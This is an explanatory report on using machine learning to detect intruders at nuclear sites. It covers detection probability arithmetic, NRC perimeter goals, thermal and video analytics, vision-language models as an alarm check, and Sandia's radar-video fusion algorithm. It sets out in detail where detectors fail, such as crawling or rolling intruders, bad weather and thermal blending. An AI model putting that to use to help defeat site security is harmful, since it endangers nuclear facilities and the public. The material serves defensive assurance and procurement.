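# Machine learning in the physical protection of nuclear facilities: uses, weaknesses and assurance

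## How nuclear sites detect intruders, and where machine learning is added

Nuclear power plants, fuel factories and spent fuel stores hold material that a thief could use in a crude weapon or a saboteur could release into the surroundings. Each site has a physical protection system, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and stop theft or sabotage. It includes fences, cameras, badge readers, search procedures and armed guards. The state sets how strong an adversary the system must be able to defeat (the design basis threat) and usually keeps the details secret.

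Most detection equipment follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as raising an alarm when a signal passes a set level. Laboratories and operators are now trying out learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data instead. These might pick out a person in a thermal image or recognise that wind shook the fence. Whether such a component makes a site more secure depends on where it is used in the system and what the rest of the system relies on it to do.

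### Detection, delay and response

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose guidance many states draw on for their own regulations, gives the standard account in its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021). It describes three functions: detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor, a search at the gate or a guard picks up something out of order, and it ends when somebody has correctly judged the cause. Delay means slowing the adversary, mainly with barriers. Response means getting enough trained and equipped people to the right place to interrupt the adversary and then defeat them.

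Barriers slow an intruder from the first fence onward, but only the delay that comes after detection is of any use to the guards. Ten minutes of cutting through a steel door gains them nothing if the alarm sounds as the door falls open. Analysts therefore take each route to a target and mark every point where the system could detect someone. A point is timely if the guards, counting from the first sensor signal there, can reach the intruder before the job is done. The last timely point on a route is its critical detection point. For a route with K timely points, the IAEA gives the probability of interrupting the intruder as

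P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P_D1) × (1 − P_D2) × … × (1 − P_DK)

where each P_D is the probability of detection at one of those points.

Suppose guards need four minutes from the first sensor signal to reach an intruder, who has eight minutes of work left at the perimeter fence, five at the building door and one at the inner room. Detection at the fence or the door is therefore timely, but detection in the inner room is not. If the probability of detection is 0.8 at the fence and 0.7 at the door, the chance of interruption is 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 0.94. The sensor in the inner room adds nothing to that, however good it is. If the alarm operator takes ninety seconds longer to decide what the picture shows, the guards arrive after five and a half minutes, detection at the door is no longer timely, and the chance of interruption falls to 0.80. A machine learning component that waits for more evidence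 before it raises an alarm also reduces the time guards have to respond.

The formula also treats the chances of detection at different points as independent. Two cameras that run the same trained model may well miss the same person for the same reason, in which case the true chance of detection is lower than the formula gives. Older IAEA advice to combine different types of sensors, so that one method cannot defeat several of them, also applies here.

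### One alarm, from the fence to the guards

Detection begins with sensing, and a common perimeter sensor is the microwave link. A transmitter at one end of a strip of cleared ground sends a beam to a receiver at the other, and a body in the beam changes the energy that arrives. When the change passes a set level, the receiver raises an alarm. In *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civil nuclear sites, advises operators to divide the perimeter into separately alarmed stretches, called detection zones. Each zone should generally be no longer than 100 metres, so that a person standing at one end can observe all of it.

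The alarm goes to the central alarm station, the room where operators judge alarms. A console sounds, the screen marks the zone, and the same signal should bring up the camera that covers it. The operator then looks for the cause, a step called assessment. It may be a deer, a blown plastic sheet or a person. If it is a person, the operator calls out the guards by radio and keeps telling them where the intruder is.

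An alarm can be assessed only while its cause is still in view. The NRC recommends about 6 metres of clear ground on either side of the barrier and assumes an intruder runs at about 5 metres per second. At that speed, the intruder is in front of the camera for less than two and a half seconds, not counting the time to get over the barrier. This is why the agency is interested in equipment that stores video frames from just before, during and after the alarm.

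A large site may have several hundred cameras and sensors. When alarms arrive together, software sorts them by hand-written criteria that the IAEA lists, such as how many sensors in the zone responded, how far apart in time they did so, and whether neighbouring zones stayed quiet. Operators still have to assess every alarm. A learned filter would take over part of this sorting.

Because an intruder has to pass through both steps to count as detected, the IAEA multiplies them:

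probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of correct assessment

If a sensor responds to 95% of intruders and the operator judges 90% of those alarms correctly, the site detects 85.5% of intruders. A better sensor can lower that rate. If it responds to 99% of intruders, but the extra alarms tire the operator, who then judges only 80% of alarms from intruders correctly, the site detects about 79%.

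American documents use "detection" in two ways. The US Department of Energy follows the IAEA and uses it for sensing and assessment together, while the NRC uses it for sensing alone and treats assessment separately. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the Department of Energy, therefore uses "probability of sensing" where the NRC would use "probability of detection". A buyer who reads "95% detection" in a brochure should ask which meaning is intended, since the figure may not include the operator's assessment. From here on, detection means sensing followed by correct assessment.

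### The American target for a perimeter

American developers still measure perimeter sensors against the figures in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.44 (1997). The system should have a 90% probability, at 95% confidence, of detecting a person who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether that person walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls through the zone. The confidence requirement protects against a lucky run of tests. The system should also produce no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day.

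A nuisance alarm has a known harmless cause, such as an animal or rain, while a false alarm has no identifiable cause. Some sources define these terms differently. The IAEA reserves "false alarm" for alarms that the equipment itself generates through poor design or a failing part, while Russell counts every alarm without an intruder as a nuisance alarm. Rates from different reports may therefore cover different kinds of alarm.

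These figures are design goals in a guidance document, and a licensee may propose another way of meeting the underlying regulations. In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, staff call the guide "technically out of date" and say it does not account for new technologies that need different testing. The NRC's 2023 draft of the next revision, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*, keeps the 35-kilogram intruder and both alarm limits. The NRC had not issued the final version as of September 2026, when its public list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, still showed the 1997 revision as the latest.

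A goal of one alarm of each kind per zone per day still allows many alarms across a whole site. In *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, Russell (2026) describes a simulated small modular reactor, a plant much smaller than today's usual ones, with an outer fence 1,920 metres long. Divided into 100-metre zones, the fence would have 20. The site could meet the goal while its operators received 40 harmless alarms a day, or one every 36 minutes, year after year, perhaps without ever facing a real intruder.

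### Why a more sensitive sensor raises more alarms

A perimeter sensor measures disturbances in a beam, a field or a wire, which many things besides people can cause. The speeds in the NRC guide range from a crawl of about 3 centimetres per second to a run of 5 metres per second. A setting low enough to detect a small person crawling will also respond to foxes, moving grass and heavy rain. A higher setting filters out the foxes but also misses some people.

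The IAEA lists three remedies for nuisance alarms. Operators can remove the causes, for instance by clearing vegetation or diverting rainwater away from the sensors. They can also lower the sensitivity and accept the risk of missing someone, or filter the alarms. The simplest filter joins two sensors of different types and raises an alarm only if both respond. Wind may set off one sensor and sunlight the other, but the two seldom respond to such causes at the same time. This filter also misses more intruders. If two independent sensors each respond to 95% of intruders, both will respond to only about 90%. Machine learning could filter alarms with a smaller loss of detection, because it can take into account the shape, speed and path of whatever caused the disturbance.

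How much a filter helps depends on the site, and a demonstration over a few dry days is a poor way to find out. Nuisance alarm rates vary so much with location and sensor type that the NRC advises operators to collect data for a full year after installation before settling on a rate for their own perimeter.

### What a trained classifier does

The learned component in most of these products is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes such as "person" and "not a person". Developers collect and label examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, so nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. In *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, Eggers and Sample (2020) of Idaho National Laboratory distinguish the training data that shape the model, the validation data that developers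 use to check it, and the new data that it processes in service.

The classifier gives each new input a score, often between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the input resembles the "person" examples. The operator or vendor sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alarm. A miss is a person who scores below the threshold, and a false positive is a harmless event that scores above it. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as does changing the sensitivity setting on a microwave link. Reducing both requires a better model or better data.

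Another set of invented figures shows why a buyer should ask for the two error rates separately. Suppose a test includes 100 staged crossings and 1,000 harmless events:

| Threshold | Crossings that raise an alarm | Missed crossings | Harmless events that raise an alarm | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 2 | 60 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 91 | 9 | 10 | 98% |

The higher threshold is more accurate but misses more than four times as many intruders. Harmless events outnumber intruders in any realistic test, so accuracy depends mostly on how those events are classified.

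Some models work without labels. Eggers and Sample describe a perimeter system that trains on sensor data from normal operation, including known disturbances such as bad weather, and raises an alert when new data depart from that pattern. An alert from such a model means only that something is unusual, so someone still has to find out what it is.

Both kinds of model depend on training data that resembles conditions at the site. A mismatch between the two is known as distribution shift, and ordinary changes can cause it. A developer might train on summer footage from a desert test range when the customer's site has snow, a contractor might replace a camera with one that has a different lens, or a new building might cast a shadow across the zone. The model still produces scores in each case, and the scores don't show whether the scene is unfamiliar. Conventional sensors drift too, and the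 IAEA warns that no one can assign a fixed probability of detection to any sensor, because installation, age and weather all change it. But an engineer can usually say which physical changes matter for a microwave link, which is harder to know in advance for a trained model.

Detection models are hard to train for nuclear perimeters because there are so few real intrusions to learn from. Developers have to stage crossings, borrow footage from elsewhere or generate artificial data. In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) describe a similar shortage of real-time data from operating nuclear plants. Developers of nuclear models often fill that gap with synthetic data, but Case Lackner and Zarka warn that such data may not cover the abnormal conditions an adversary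 would create. Their warning is about plant data in general, but it applies at least as strongly to intrusion data.

### Four places for a learned component

Learned components enter the protection system at four points.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising intruders | Video or thermal images | A new alarm, or a label on an existing one | No alarm, or an operator who dismisses a real one |
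| Filtering or fusing alarms | Signals from several sensors | One alarm decision | A real alarm that never reaches the console |
| Checking identity | A face, fingerprint or other trait at the gate | A match or mismatch with the enrolled person | An impostor inside the site |
| Flagging unusual behaviour | Entry records and computer logs | A person or event for review | An insider who carries on unnoticed |

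The first two uses directly affect the probability of detection, but they can change different factors in it. A camera model that raises its own alarms is a sensor, whereas the same model aids assessment when it labels alarms from a fence sensor. If a site uses one model for both jobs, it loses the independent check that assessment is supposed to provide.

A filter between the sensors and the console adds a third factor to the detection calculation, the share of real alarms it passes. If the earlier site, with 95% sensing and 90% correct assessment, adds a filter that passes 97% of real alarms, detection falls from 85.5% to about 83%. The filter improves detection only if having fewer nuisance alarms raises operators' correct assessment to about 93% or more. When a vendor reports a large cut in nuisance alarms, the buyer also needs to know how many real alarms the filter removed and whether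 operators' assessment improved.

Identity checks and behaviour monitoring are meant to catch impostors who come in through the gate and insiders who use their authorised access to steal, sabotage or help others do so. Fence sensors don't detect an employee who enters with a valid badge, and the IAEA points out that insiders also have authority over colleagues and detailed knowledge of the site. The behaviour programs that Eggers and Sample describe monitor for unusual file downloads, USB use, logins and movements in and out of buildings. Their alerts usually lead to an inquiry rather than an immediate response, so response-time calculations don't suit them well.

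### Who uses it so far, and why operators want it

There is little public evidence that nuclear sites routinely use machine learning for physical protection. In 2020 Eggers and Sample called the use of AI in nuclear security "currently limited". They listed facial recognition and the identification of abnormal behaviour as current applications in physical protection, and expected improved data fusion in the medium to long term. In 2026 Case Lackner and Zarka listed anomaly detection, intrusion detection and automated alert assessment as current applications in physical and cyber security, and included video analytics and identity verification among "current and emerging" ones. They did not name a site that uses any of them. Sites have good reason to keep their defences secret, so the lack of named examples does not prove that use is rare, but outsiders cannot learn from published sources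 how these systems perform in daily service.

The best-documented American project, Sandia's fusion algorithm, is still a pilot. According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), the algorithm uses deliberate motion to distinguish intruders from natural alarm sources. It has been through several rounds of trials, but Russell's 2026 slides show commercialisation finishing in September 2028.

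Case Lackner and Zarka give several reasons for the slow pace. The average operating reactor is 32 years old, and its designers did not plan for modern digital systems. New plants take so long to license and build that the electronics in the design can be out of date by the time the plant opens. Regulators demand extensive evidence, and people in the industry remember that a single accident can set it back for decades.

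Operators are still interested, first because they want to cut costs. Russell's 2025 plan describes the large on-site security programmes required at US plants since the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a key factor in the plants' high operating costs, at a time when they also face pressure from cheap gas and subsidised renewables. It gives no dollar figures. Russell's 2026 slides estimate that the perimeter for the simulated small reactor would be 40% cheaper than a traditional design. The saving comes from leaving out trenches for power and data cables, field distribution boxes, separate sectors and lighting, although according to the slides guards may still need some of the lights. This is the developer's own estimate for a site that exists only as a test layout. It covers only construction, so it is not evidence that a plant could employ fewer guards, who are an annual cost.

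The second reason for adding machine learning is to reduce the number of harmless alarms, so that operators have more time to assess each remaining one. The IAEA warns designers against overloading alarm station staff with information. This seems the stronger reason, because it addresses the assessment half of the detection formula, which better sensors either don't improve or make worse.

A vendor's quotation may omit costs that reduce both gains. Case Lackner and Zarka argue that an operator should count the extra physical and cyber protection that the new components need, and they expect the result to differ between old and new plants. A new design can include the networks and their protection from the start, but an existing plant has to fit them around equipment from the 1970s and 1980s and may spend the savings on that work.

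## Choosing cameras and thermal imagers that recognise intruders

Buyers of video analytics choose a camera, the software that interprets its pictures and, less visibly, the footage used to train that software. The software cannot restore detail that the lens did not capture, and a sharp picture is of little use if the software was trained only on footage of people standing upright.

### From changed pixels to tracked people

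Early systems looked for changes in the picture. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022), a survey partly written by staff of the analytics vendor Foxstream, describes the main methods. Temporal differencing subtracts one frame from the next and marks the pixels that changed. Background subtraction compares each frame with a model of the empty scene. Both methods detect patches of changed pixels without identifying them, so a shadow or a shaking branch can raise an alarm. Engineers filter the patches with hand-written rules. The software might ignore anything outside the protected area, anything too small to be a person at that distance, and anything without a steady path, such as rain.

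Neural networks added the ability to recognise objects. A detector such as YOLO, a widely used family of fast networks, draws boxes around the objects in a frame and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Its early layers respond to edges and its later layers to combinations of edges, such as limbs and wheels. Developers train it on pictures with boxes drawn and labelled by hand. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, usually by predicting where each one should appear next. An alarm rule sets how long a tracked person or vehicle must be present before the alarm sounds. Among the systems in the survey, one requires three frames and another two seconds of movement towards the target.

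Lohani and colleagues also tested two complete systems on the i-LIDS sterile zone footage, a UK Home Office collection of staged intrusions at a fence. One system combined YOLO with a tracker. The other, based on their own earlier design, was trained only on scenes without intruders and raised an alarm when the picture no longer resembled them. The YOLO system classified more individual frames correctly, but it kept losing people and finding them again, so one intruder could cause a string of alarms. The other system raised fewer alarms and was better at raising them within one or two seconds, though birds and flickering lights also set it off. Accuracy per frame is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a system will alert the alarm station to an intruder, and a buyer should ask for results per intrusion.

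### Visible, near-infrared and thermal cameras

Lohani and colleagues compare the three usual types of camera as follows. The costs are relative to a visible-light camera in 2022.

| Camera | Strengths | Weaknesses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Picture looks natural to an operator | Needs lighting at night; fog, rain and snow shorten its range | 1 |
| Near-infrared, with its own lamp | Works in low light | Rain shows as thick streaks; the camera attracts insects and spiders, which cause alarms | 1.5 to 2 |
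| Thermal | Needs no lamp, ignores shadows, copes better with weather, sees far | A person blends into a background of similar temperature | At least 6 |

*Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) reports a roadside test in which a thermal system recognised deer within 40 feet (12 metres) with over 95% accuracy in clear, mild weather. Darkness, fog and light rain made almost no difference to the thermal system, whereas the accuracy of ordinary cameras fell below 60% at night. Above 90°F (32°C), the thermal system's accuracy dropped to 75–80%, and sun-heated rocks raised its false positive rate to 8–12%. Twelve metres is much shorter than a 100-metre detection zone, so the 95% figure would not apply to a perimeter. Heat would probably have a similar effect there, so a site in a hot climate should run trials on summer afternoons as well as at night.

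Range depends largely on pixels on target, the number of pixels that the intruder covers in the picture. The width of the scene at a given distance is

scene width = 2 × distance × tan(angle of view ÷ 2)

A thermal camera with 640 pixels across and a 30-degree lens covers a scene about 54 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres, which gives 12 pixels per metre. A standing adult is about 21 pixels tall at that distance, but someone on hands and knees is only about 7. A 15-degree lens roughly doubles both figures but halves the width of the scene, so the site may need more cameras. A specification should therefore state the minimum number of pixels for the lowest posture at the far end of the zone.

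Enlarging a coarse thermal image does not make up for its low resolution. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a monitor they are developing for older people living alone. They averaged thermal video of staged falls from 32 × 24 pixels down to 8 × 6 and displayed both versions at the same size. The software recognised 69% of the falls at the higher resolution and 34% at the lower.

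Even detectors built to find small targets often miss them. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that the best combinations of model and training data missed more than 40% of drones. A perimeter camera should do better at detecting people, who are much larger than drones. The choice of training data affected the results more than the choice of model, which is the more useful finding for a buyer.

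A site that can afford both types could use the thermal camera to raise alarms and a visible-light camera, with lighting, to show operators what caused them. Using both cameras' outputs to decide whether to raise an alarm is a form of sensor fusion, which the next section covers.

### Sandia's 2018 study of frame sequences

In 2018, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues at Sandia published *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, an early attempt to apply neural networks to this problem. They wanted software to examine the video after a fence sensor raised an alarm. If the software classified the cause as harmless with high confidence, it would log the alarm without showing it to the operator. If its confidence was low, it would show the operator the alarm and the most likely cause. If it identified an intruder with high confidence, it would alert the operator.

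The researchers used the i-LIDS footage, which includes people walking, running and rolling by day and night, along with animals and rain. They cut it into short clips and sorted these into "background" and "person". They then took an image network that other developers had trained, removed its final classification layer, and used it to turn each frame into a list of features. Two models processed these features in frame order. One was a long short-term memory network, which learns what to keep from earlier frames and what to discard. The other was a liquid state machine, a fixed network with random connections whose changing state feeds a small trained classifier.

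The long short-term memory network classified 93.1% of clips correctly and the liquid state machine 92.3%. Averaging their outputs gave 92.7%, no better than the long short-term memory network alone. With an older image network, all three results fell to between 86% and 89%. The order of frames carried information, as the long short-term memory network's accuracy rose from 88.0% with one frame per clip to 93.1% with ten frames spread over two seconds.

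Even so, Galiardi and colleagues report that their group's earlier method, which judged each frame alone, did better. Stubbs, Birch and colleagues (2017), in *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning*, had adapted the image network to security footage, a step the 2018 study left for later. The 2018 study also used footage from only two camera positions and did not test the models at another site. The researchers made many clips from each video by sliding a window along it, and the paper does not specify whether clips from one video could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, 93.1% is too high an estimate for a new fence.

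The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its plan for handling alarms is still relevant to buyers. A site that adopts such a filter could send operators a random sample of the suppressed alarms to estimate how often the filter hides a real intrusion.

### One nuisance alarm in 864,000 frames

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day. If the software judges each frame separately, and the site will accept one nuisance alarm a day from that camera, the software can wrongly flag only one empty frame in 864,000, or about 1.2 in a million.

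Published error rates are far higher than one nuisance alarm a day. *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a study of person detection from small aircraft, reports 0.012 false detections per empty frame at one threshold, or more than 10,000 a day at 10 frames a second. At the strictest threshold the rate rounded to zero, but the test contained only 4,200 frames, or seven minutes of video at that frame rate, which is too short to show that a detector would raise only one nuisance alarm a day.

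Developers therefore require persistence: a detection must last for several frames before it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of empty frames, or about 8,640 wrong frames a day, and the alarm requires three wrong frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the camera would raise about 0.9 nuisance alarms a day. Without persistence, the detector's error rate would have to be about 1.2 in a million to keep nuisance alarms to about one a day.

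But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a bush that resembles a person in one frame will probably resemble one a tenth of a second later. If each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same 8,640 wrong frames fall into about 864 episodes averaging ten frames each. Since 81% of those episodes last at least three frames, the camera raises about 700 nuisance alarms a day.

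The aerial study shows this kind of clustering. At its lowest threshold, a video of dense, swaying vegetation produced 0.65 false detections per frame, against 0.17 to 0.19 in two calmer videos. The developers added a check on whether the movement over several frames resembled a person's, and the rate at the 0.012 threshold fell to 0.004. This two-thirds reduction is worthwhile, but far smaller than the several-thousandfold reduction that independent errors would give.

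Requiring a detection to persist over several frames also delays the alarm. Three frames take less than a third of a second, but a two-second rule takes up most of the time a running intruder spends on the cleared ground. A model that fails to recognise a crawling person in one frame is likely to fail in the next, so a longer confirmation rule makes it more likely that the crossing raises no alarm.

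Sandia's plan avoids much of this problem because the software examines video only after another sensor has raised an alarm. If a zone has two harmless alarms a day and the software wrongly lets through 7% of them, the operator receives about one a week. The same error rate would make the software unusable as a sensor that classifies every frame.

### Vision-language models as a second check

A vision-language model takes pictures and a written question, and answers in words. A site could send it a short clip after each alarm and ask whether a person is crossing the fence, without first training it on local footage. In September 2025 Pao wrote in the trade article *Large-scale AI models in perimeter security* that the usefulness of such models in this field "remains to be seen". Tests since then on related tasks have produced few false alarms but many misses.

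Junca and Junca used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model, to detect falls in thermal clips from an occupied room. It raised no false alarms on 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, and it recognised four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. For comparison, they trained two conventional detectors on laboratory footage. These recognised 94% and 100% of laboratory falls by people they had not been trained on, but in the room they raised 24 and 14 false alarms a day. Gemini did much better on false alarms, but the test was short, so its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day at 95% confidence.

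One instruction to the model, not to count a person who goes out of view, caused most of the missed falls in the room. Without it, the model recognised all nine falls but also mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. Changing the wording can affect both missed events and false alarms, as changing the threshold does in a conventional detector, so a site should repeat its tests after every change to the wording.

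The site should also retest when the supplier updates the model. Given the same laboratory clips and instructions, an older Gemini version recognised 86% of falls and the newest only 69%. Even when the version did not change, identical requests produced different answers on 4% of clips.

Speed is another obstacle. The median response time for a clip from the room was 21 seconds, one in ten responses took more than 74 seconds, and for part of the study the service took minutes or did not respond. Operators should therefore see each clip at once, without waiting for the model's output. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) gives 0.5 to 3 seconds per clip for a model on the user's own hardware, which would also keep footage on site. The full chain of detector, tracker and language model had not yet been tested in a shop.

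*AI4Fire* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pictures from fixed wildfire cameras. The models recognised 51% to 64% of the frames with smoke. Adding an earlier picture from the same camera for comparison raised the range to 55% to 74%, while false positives on clear frames stayed at or below 6%. A perimeter camera could easily supply an earlier picture for comparison, because it always views the same ground.

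These models can also search recordings after an incident. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on a collection of crime videos. The most reliable one flagged something relevant in more than 66% of videos and cut review time by more than 85%. That could help an investigator who can go back to the full recording, but the miss rate is too high for a live alarm filter.

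None of these tests involved intruders at a fence, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, a filter that passed 74% of real alarms, the best result in the wildfire test, would cut detection at the earlier example site from 85.5% to about 63%. For now, it is safer to show the operator every alarm, with the model's description added.

### Scarce footage and unusual intruders

In 2022 Lohani and colleagues knew of only one public dataset made for perimeter intrusion, i-LIDS. It covers many kinds of weather and several ways of approaching a fence, but it has only two similar camera views, and all its intruders are on foot. A model trained on it can learn what those two places look like and still do poorly elsewhere.

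Models trained on general collections of pictures of people can also miss intruders who crawl or roll. The YOLO system in the survey was trained on standing people and often failed to recognise someone within the first two seconds if they were crawling or rolling. The NRC's perimeter detection goal includes people who crawl and roll, so a model trained only on pedestrians may fail the standard test for fence sensors.

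Nguyen, Le and Hoang (2023) tried to fill the gap with synthetic pictures in *PDIWS*. They photographed men creeping, crawling, stooping and climbing with a thermal camera, then blended the figures into 50 backgrounds to make 2,500 images. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 95.5%, a score that accounts for both missed people and false detections over a range of thresholds. The test images were made by the same blending process as the training images, so the score does not show how well the detector would perform on real intrusions. Some of the missed figures were at the same temperature as the background.

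Unusual postures can also disappear from real training data. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined an automatic process for labelling workers on construction sites. Its quality filter appeared to reject kneeling and bending people more often than others, because the software was less certain where their joints were. In simulated scenes, a person detector's detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when figures adopted poses from the collection than when the same figures stood. A gap remained when the researchers matched the figures' heights in pixels, so low pixel count was not the whole cause. They recommend keeping every valid example of a person for detector training, even if the pose estimate is poor, and reporting results separately for each important posture.

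Bad weather can make a detector miss targets without any warning to the operator. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that simulated weather degraded drone detectors mainly by making them miss targets, not by causing false alarms. If the same holds for detecting people, a quiet console during a storm may mean that the detector has stopped recognising intruders. Alarm counts alone would not reveal this, so sites need to test detectors with staged crossings in poor weather.

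Such tests need footage from more than one season. *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) provides over a million thermal surveillance frames recorded over nine months, with temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip. Developers can use the dataset to compare a model's errors in winter and summer, though intruders were not its focus.

Synthetic pictures can cover conditions that are hard to stage, if they reproduce the camera's effects on the image as well as the scene. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) compared real low-light pictures of people with artificially darkened ones. On several measures, a person detector performed similarly on both only when the darkened pictures also included simulated electronic noise from the camera. Even then, the results differed on a stricter measure of how accurately the detector placed boxes around people.

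Test footage must be new to the model, whatever its source. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) found that 50 of the 76 pictures in a standard test set for camouflaged objects also appeared, sometimes cropped or resized, in common training sets. A model can score well on such a test by memorising the pictures during training. A buyer can guard against this by withholding some local footage of staged crossings from the vendor and using it for testing.

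### What to ask about a 95% cut in nuisance alarms

Vendors advertise large reductions in false alarms. Davantis' *Perimeter Security False Alarms* claims a 95% cut at real installations, and a September 2025 press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP claims more than 90% for cameras with built-in AI.

Research outside the industry shows that cuts of this size are possible. At a Romanian military academy, Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, reduced the false alarm rate of a fire and smoke detector from 52% to 4%, a cut of about 92%, by combining confirmation over several frames with other filters. The 52% came from their own unfiltered detector, which had responded to clouds and steam. The reduction depends heavily on how bad the system was before. In the aerial study, where the detector was already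 fairly selective, the motion check removed only half to two thirds of false detections.

A buyer should therefore ask for the baseline in alarms per zone per day. A 95% cut from 200 alarms a day leaves 10, still well over the NRC's goal, while the same cut from two a day leaves one every ten days. If the old system used pixel-change detection, the vendor's percentage will not apply to a fence that already has well-adjusted microwave sensors.

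The buyer also needs to know where and when the vendor measured the reduction. Junca and Junca saw how much false alarm rates can change with the setting when they moved two detectors from a laboratory to a bedroom. The NRC's advice to collect alarm data for a full year applies here too. The trial should use the site's own cameras, and operators should still receive every alarm.

Above all, the vendor should report how many intruders the system missed at the same settings that reduced nuisance alarms, because a system can also reduce them by detecting less. The results should break down staged crossings by posture, distance and weather, and give the delay before each alarm. The i-LIDS scoring rules count an alarm as correct if it comes within ten seconds, in which time an intruder running at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres.

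## Combining radar, lidar and video to cut nuisance alarms

A camera shows the direction of an object but does not measure its distance, so a drop of water on the lens can look like something large moving far away. In *New Security Concepts for Advanced Reactors*, Evans, Russell and Cipiti (2022) conclude that video analytics alone cannot meet the requirements of a high-security perimeter. They propose sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one alarm decision. A radar covering the same ground would receive no matching echo, so the software could dismiss the drop.

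The main nuclear example is Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), the pilot algorithm that Sandia developed with Management Sciences, a small company in Albuquerque. The developers ran the published tests themselves. The commercial market is also turning to sensor fusion, according to Rothman's report from a security industry conference, *The Perimeter Has Evolved From a Line Into a System* (2026).

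### What each sensor contributes

Evans and colleagues compare radar, video and lidar, which measures distance with reflected light.

| Sensor | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Measures distance and direction; works in fog and facing the sun | Responds to rain, foliage and moving fences |
| Video | Fine detail, many frames a second | No distance; loses people against the sun and in bad weather |
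| Lidar | Very accurate distance | Fog, rain, snow and dust; vibration; needs cooling |

Light rain or windblown foliage could cause most of the radars that Sandia had tested over ten years to produce 100 to 1,000 nuisance alarms in less than an hour. Price was also an obstacle, at $30,000 to $60,000 for a short-range unit, but demand from carmakers has brought simple collision-avoidance radars down to about $300.

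Blemel (2024), in *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction*, warns that extra sensors on their own add cost and nuisance alarms. If either of two sensors can raise the alarm, the operator receives the nuisance alarms of both, but if both must respond, more intruders go undetected. DMA chooses between these two rules separately for each moving object.

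### From raw hits to one alarm

Sandia's patent, *VMD fused radar* (2018), describes the method. A conventional sensor covers a narrow strip and detects an intruder at a single point. Radar and video can cover the whole width between two fences, so a person who crosses leaves a trail of 5 to 100 detections, and the trail's shape helps identify what caused the alarm.

Each sensor's software first reduces its signal to hits with a time and a position. In the patent's example, the radar reports once a second and the video ten times a second. The algorithm then searches for clusters, meaning areas that, over some period, contain more hits than the normal background would produce. To find out what is normal, it simulates the background many times and counts how often a cluster of a given size appears by chance.

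Next, the algorithm links hits into candidate tracks. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction when a new hit arrives. Two hits close together might come from one person, two birds, or a person and a bush. Multi-hypothesis tracking keeps several such explanations open and updates the probability of each as hits arrive. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based on "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) describes this as a way to avoid premature decisions, because the algorithm deals with imminent threats first and waits where more information may be coming.

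Finally, a dynamic Bayesian network scores each track on its speed, its heading, the number of hits and which sensors reported them. This type of model revises the probability of a cause as evidence accumulates. Birds and windblown debris often move too fast to be a person on foot, but a wet tumbleweed may not, so DMA also checks the heading and raises an alarm only for motion toward the protected side. If a site also needs to detect people loitering outside the fence, it needs a separate rule.

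The alarm reaches the console through the same kind of switch a microwave sensor uses, and a camera turns to the spot so the operator can assess the cause.

### When one sensor is enough

Russell's slides describe DMA as choosing when to "and" and when to "or" the sensors. Bayesian arithmetic shows how one rule can do both. For a given track,

odds of an intruder after n hits = starting odds × L1 × L2 × … × Ln

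where each L is the number of times more likely that hit is if the cause is a person than if it is harmless.

Suppose, using invented values, that the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, the alarm sounds at 10 to 1, and each hit on a steady inward path has an L of 5. If only the radar responds, the odds pass 10 to 1 at the sixth hit. If radar and video respond together, each pair of hits multiplies the odds by 25, and three pairs are enough. Agreement between sensors therefore speeds up the alarm, but if the camera fails, the radar can still raise an alarm once it has collected enough hits.

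The multiplication is valid only if the hits are independent, given their cause. Successive radar echoes from a windblown bush are not independent, and neither are successive video frames, so a system that treats each one as separate evidence will become too confident. The background model and the heading test are meant to limit this error.

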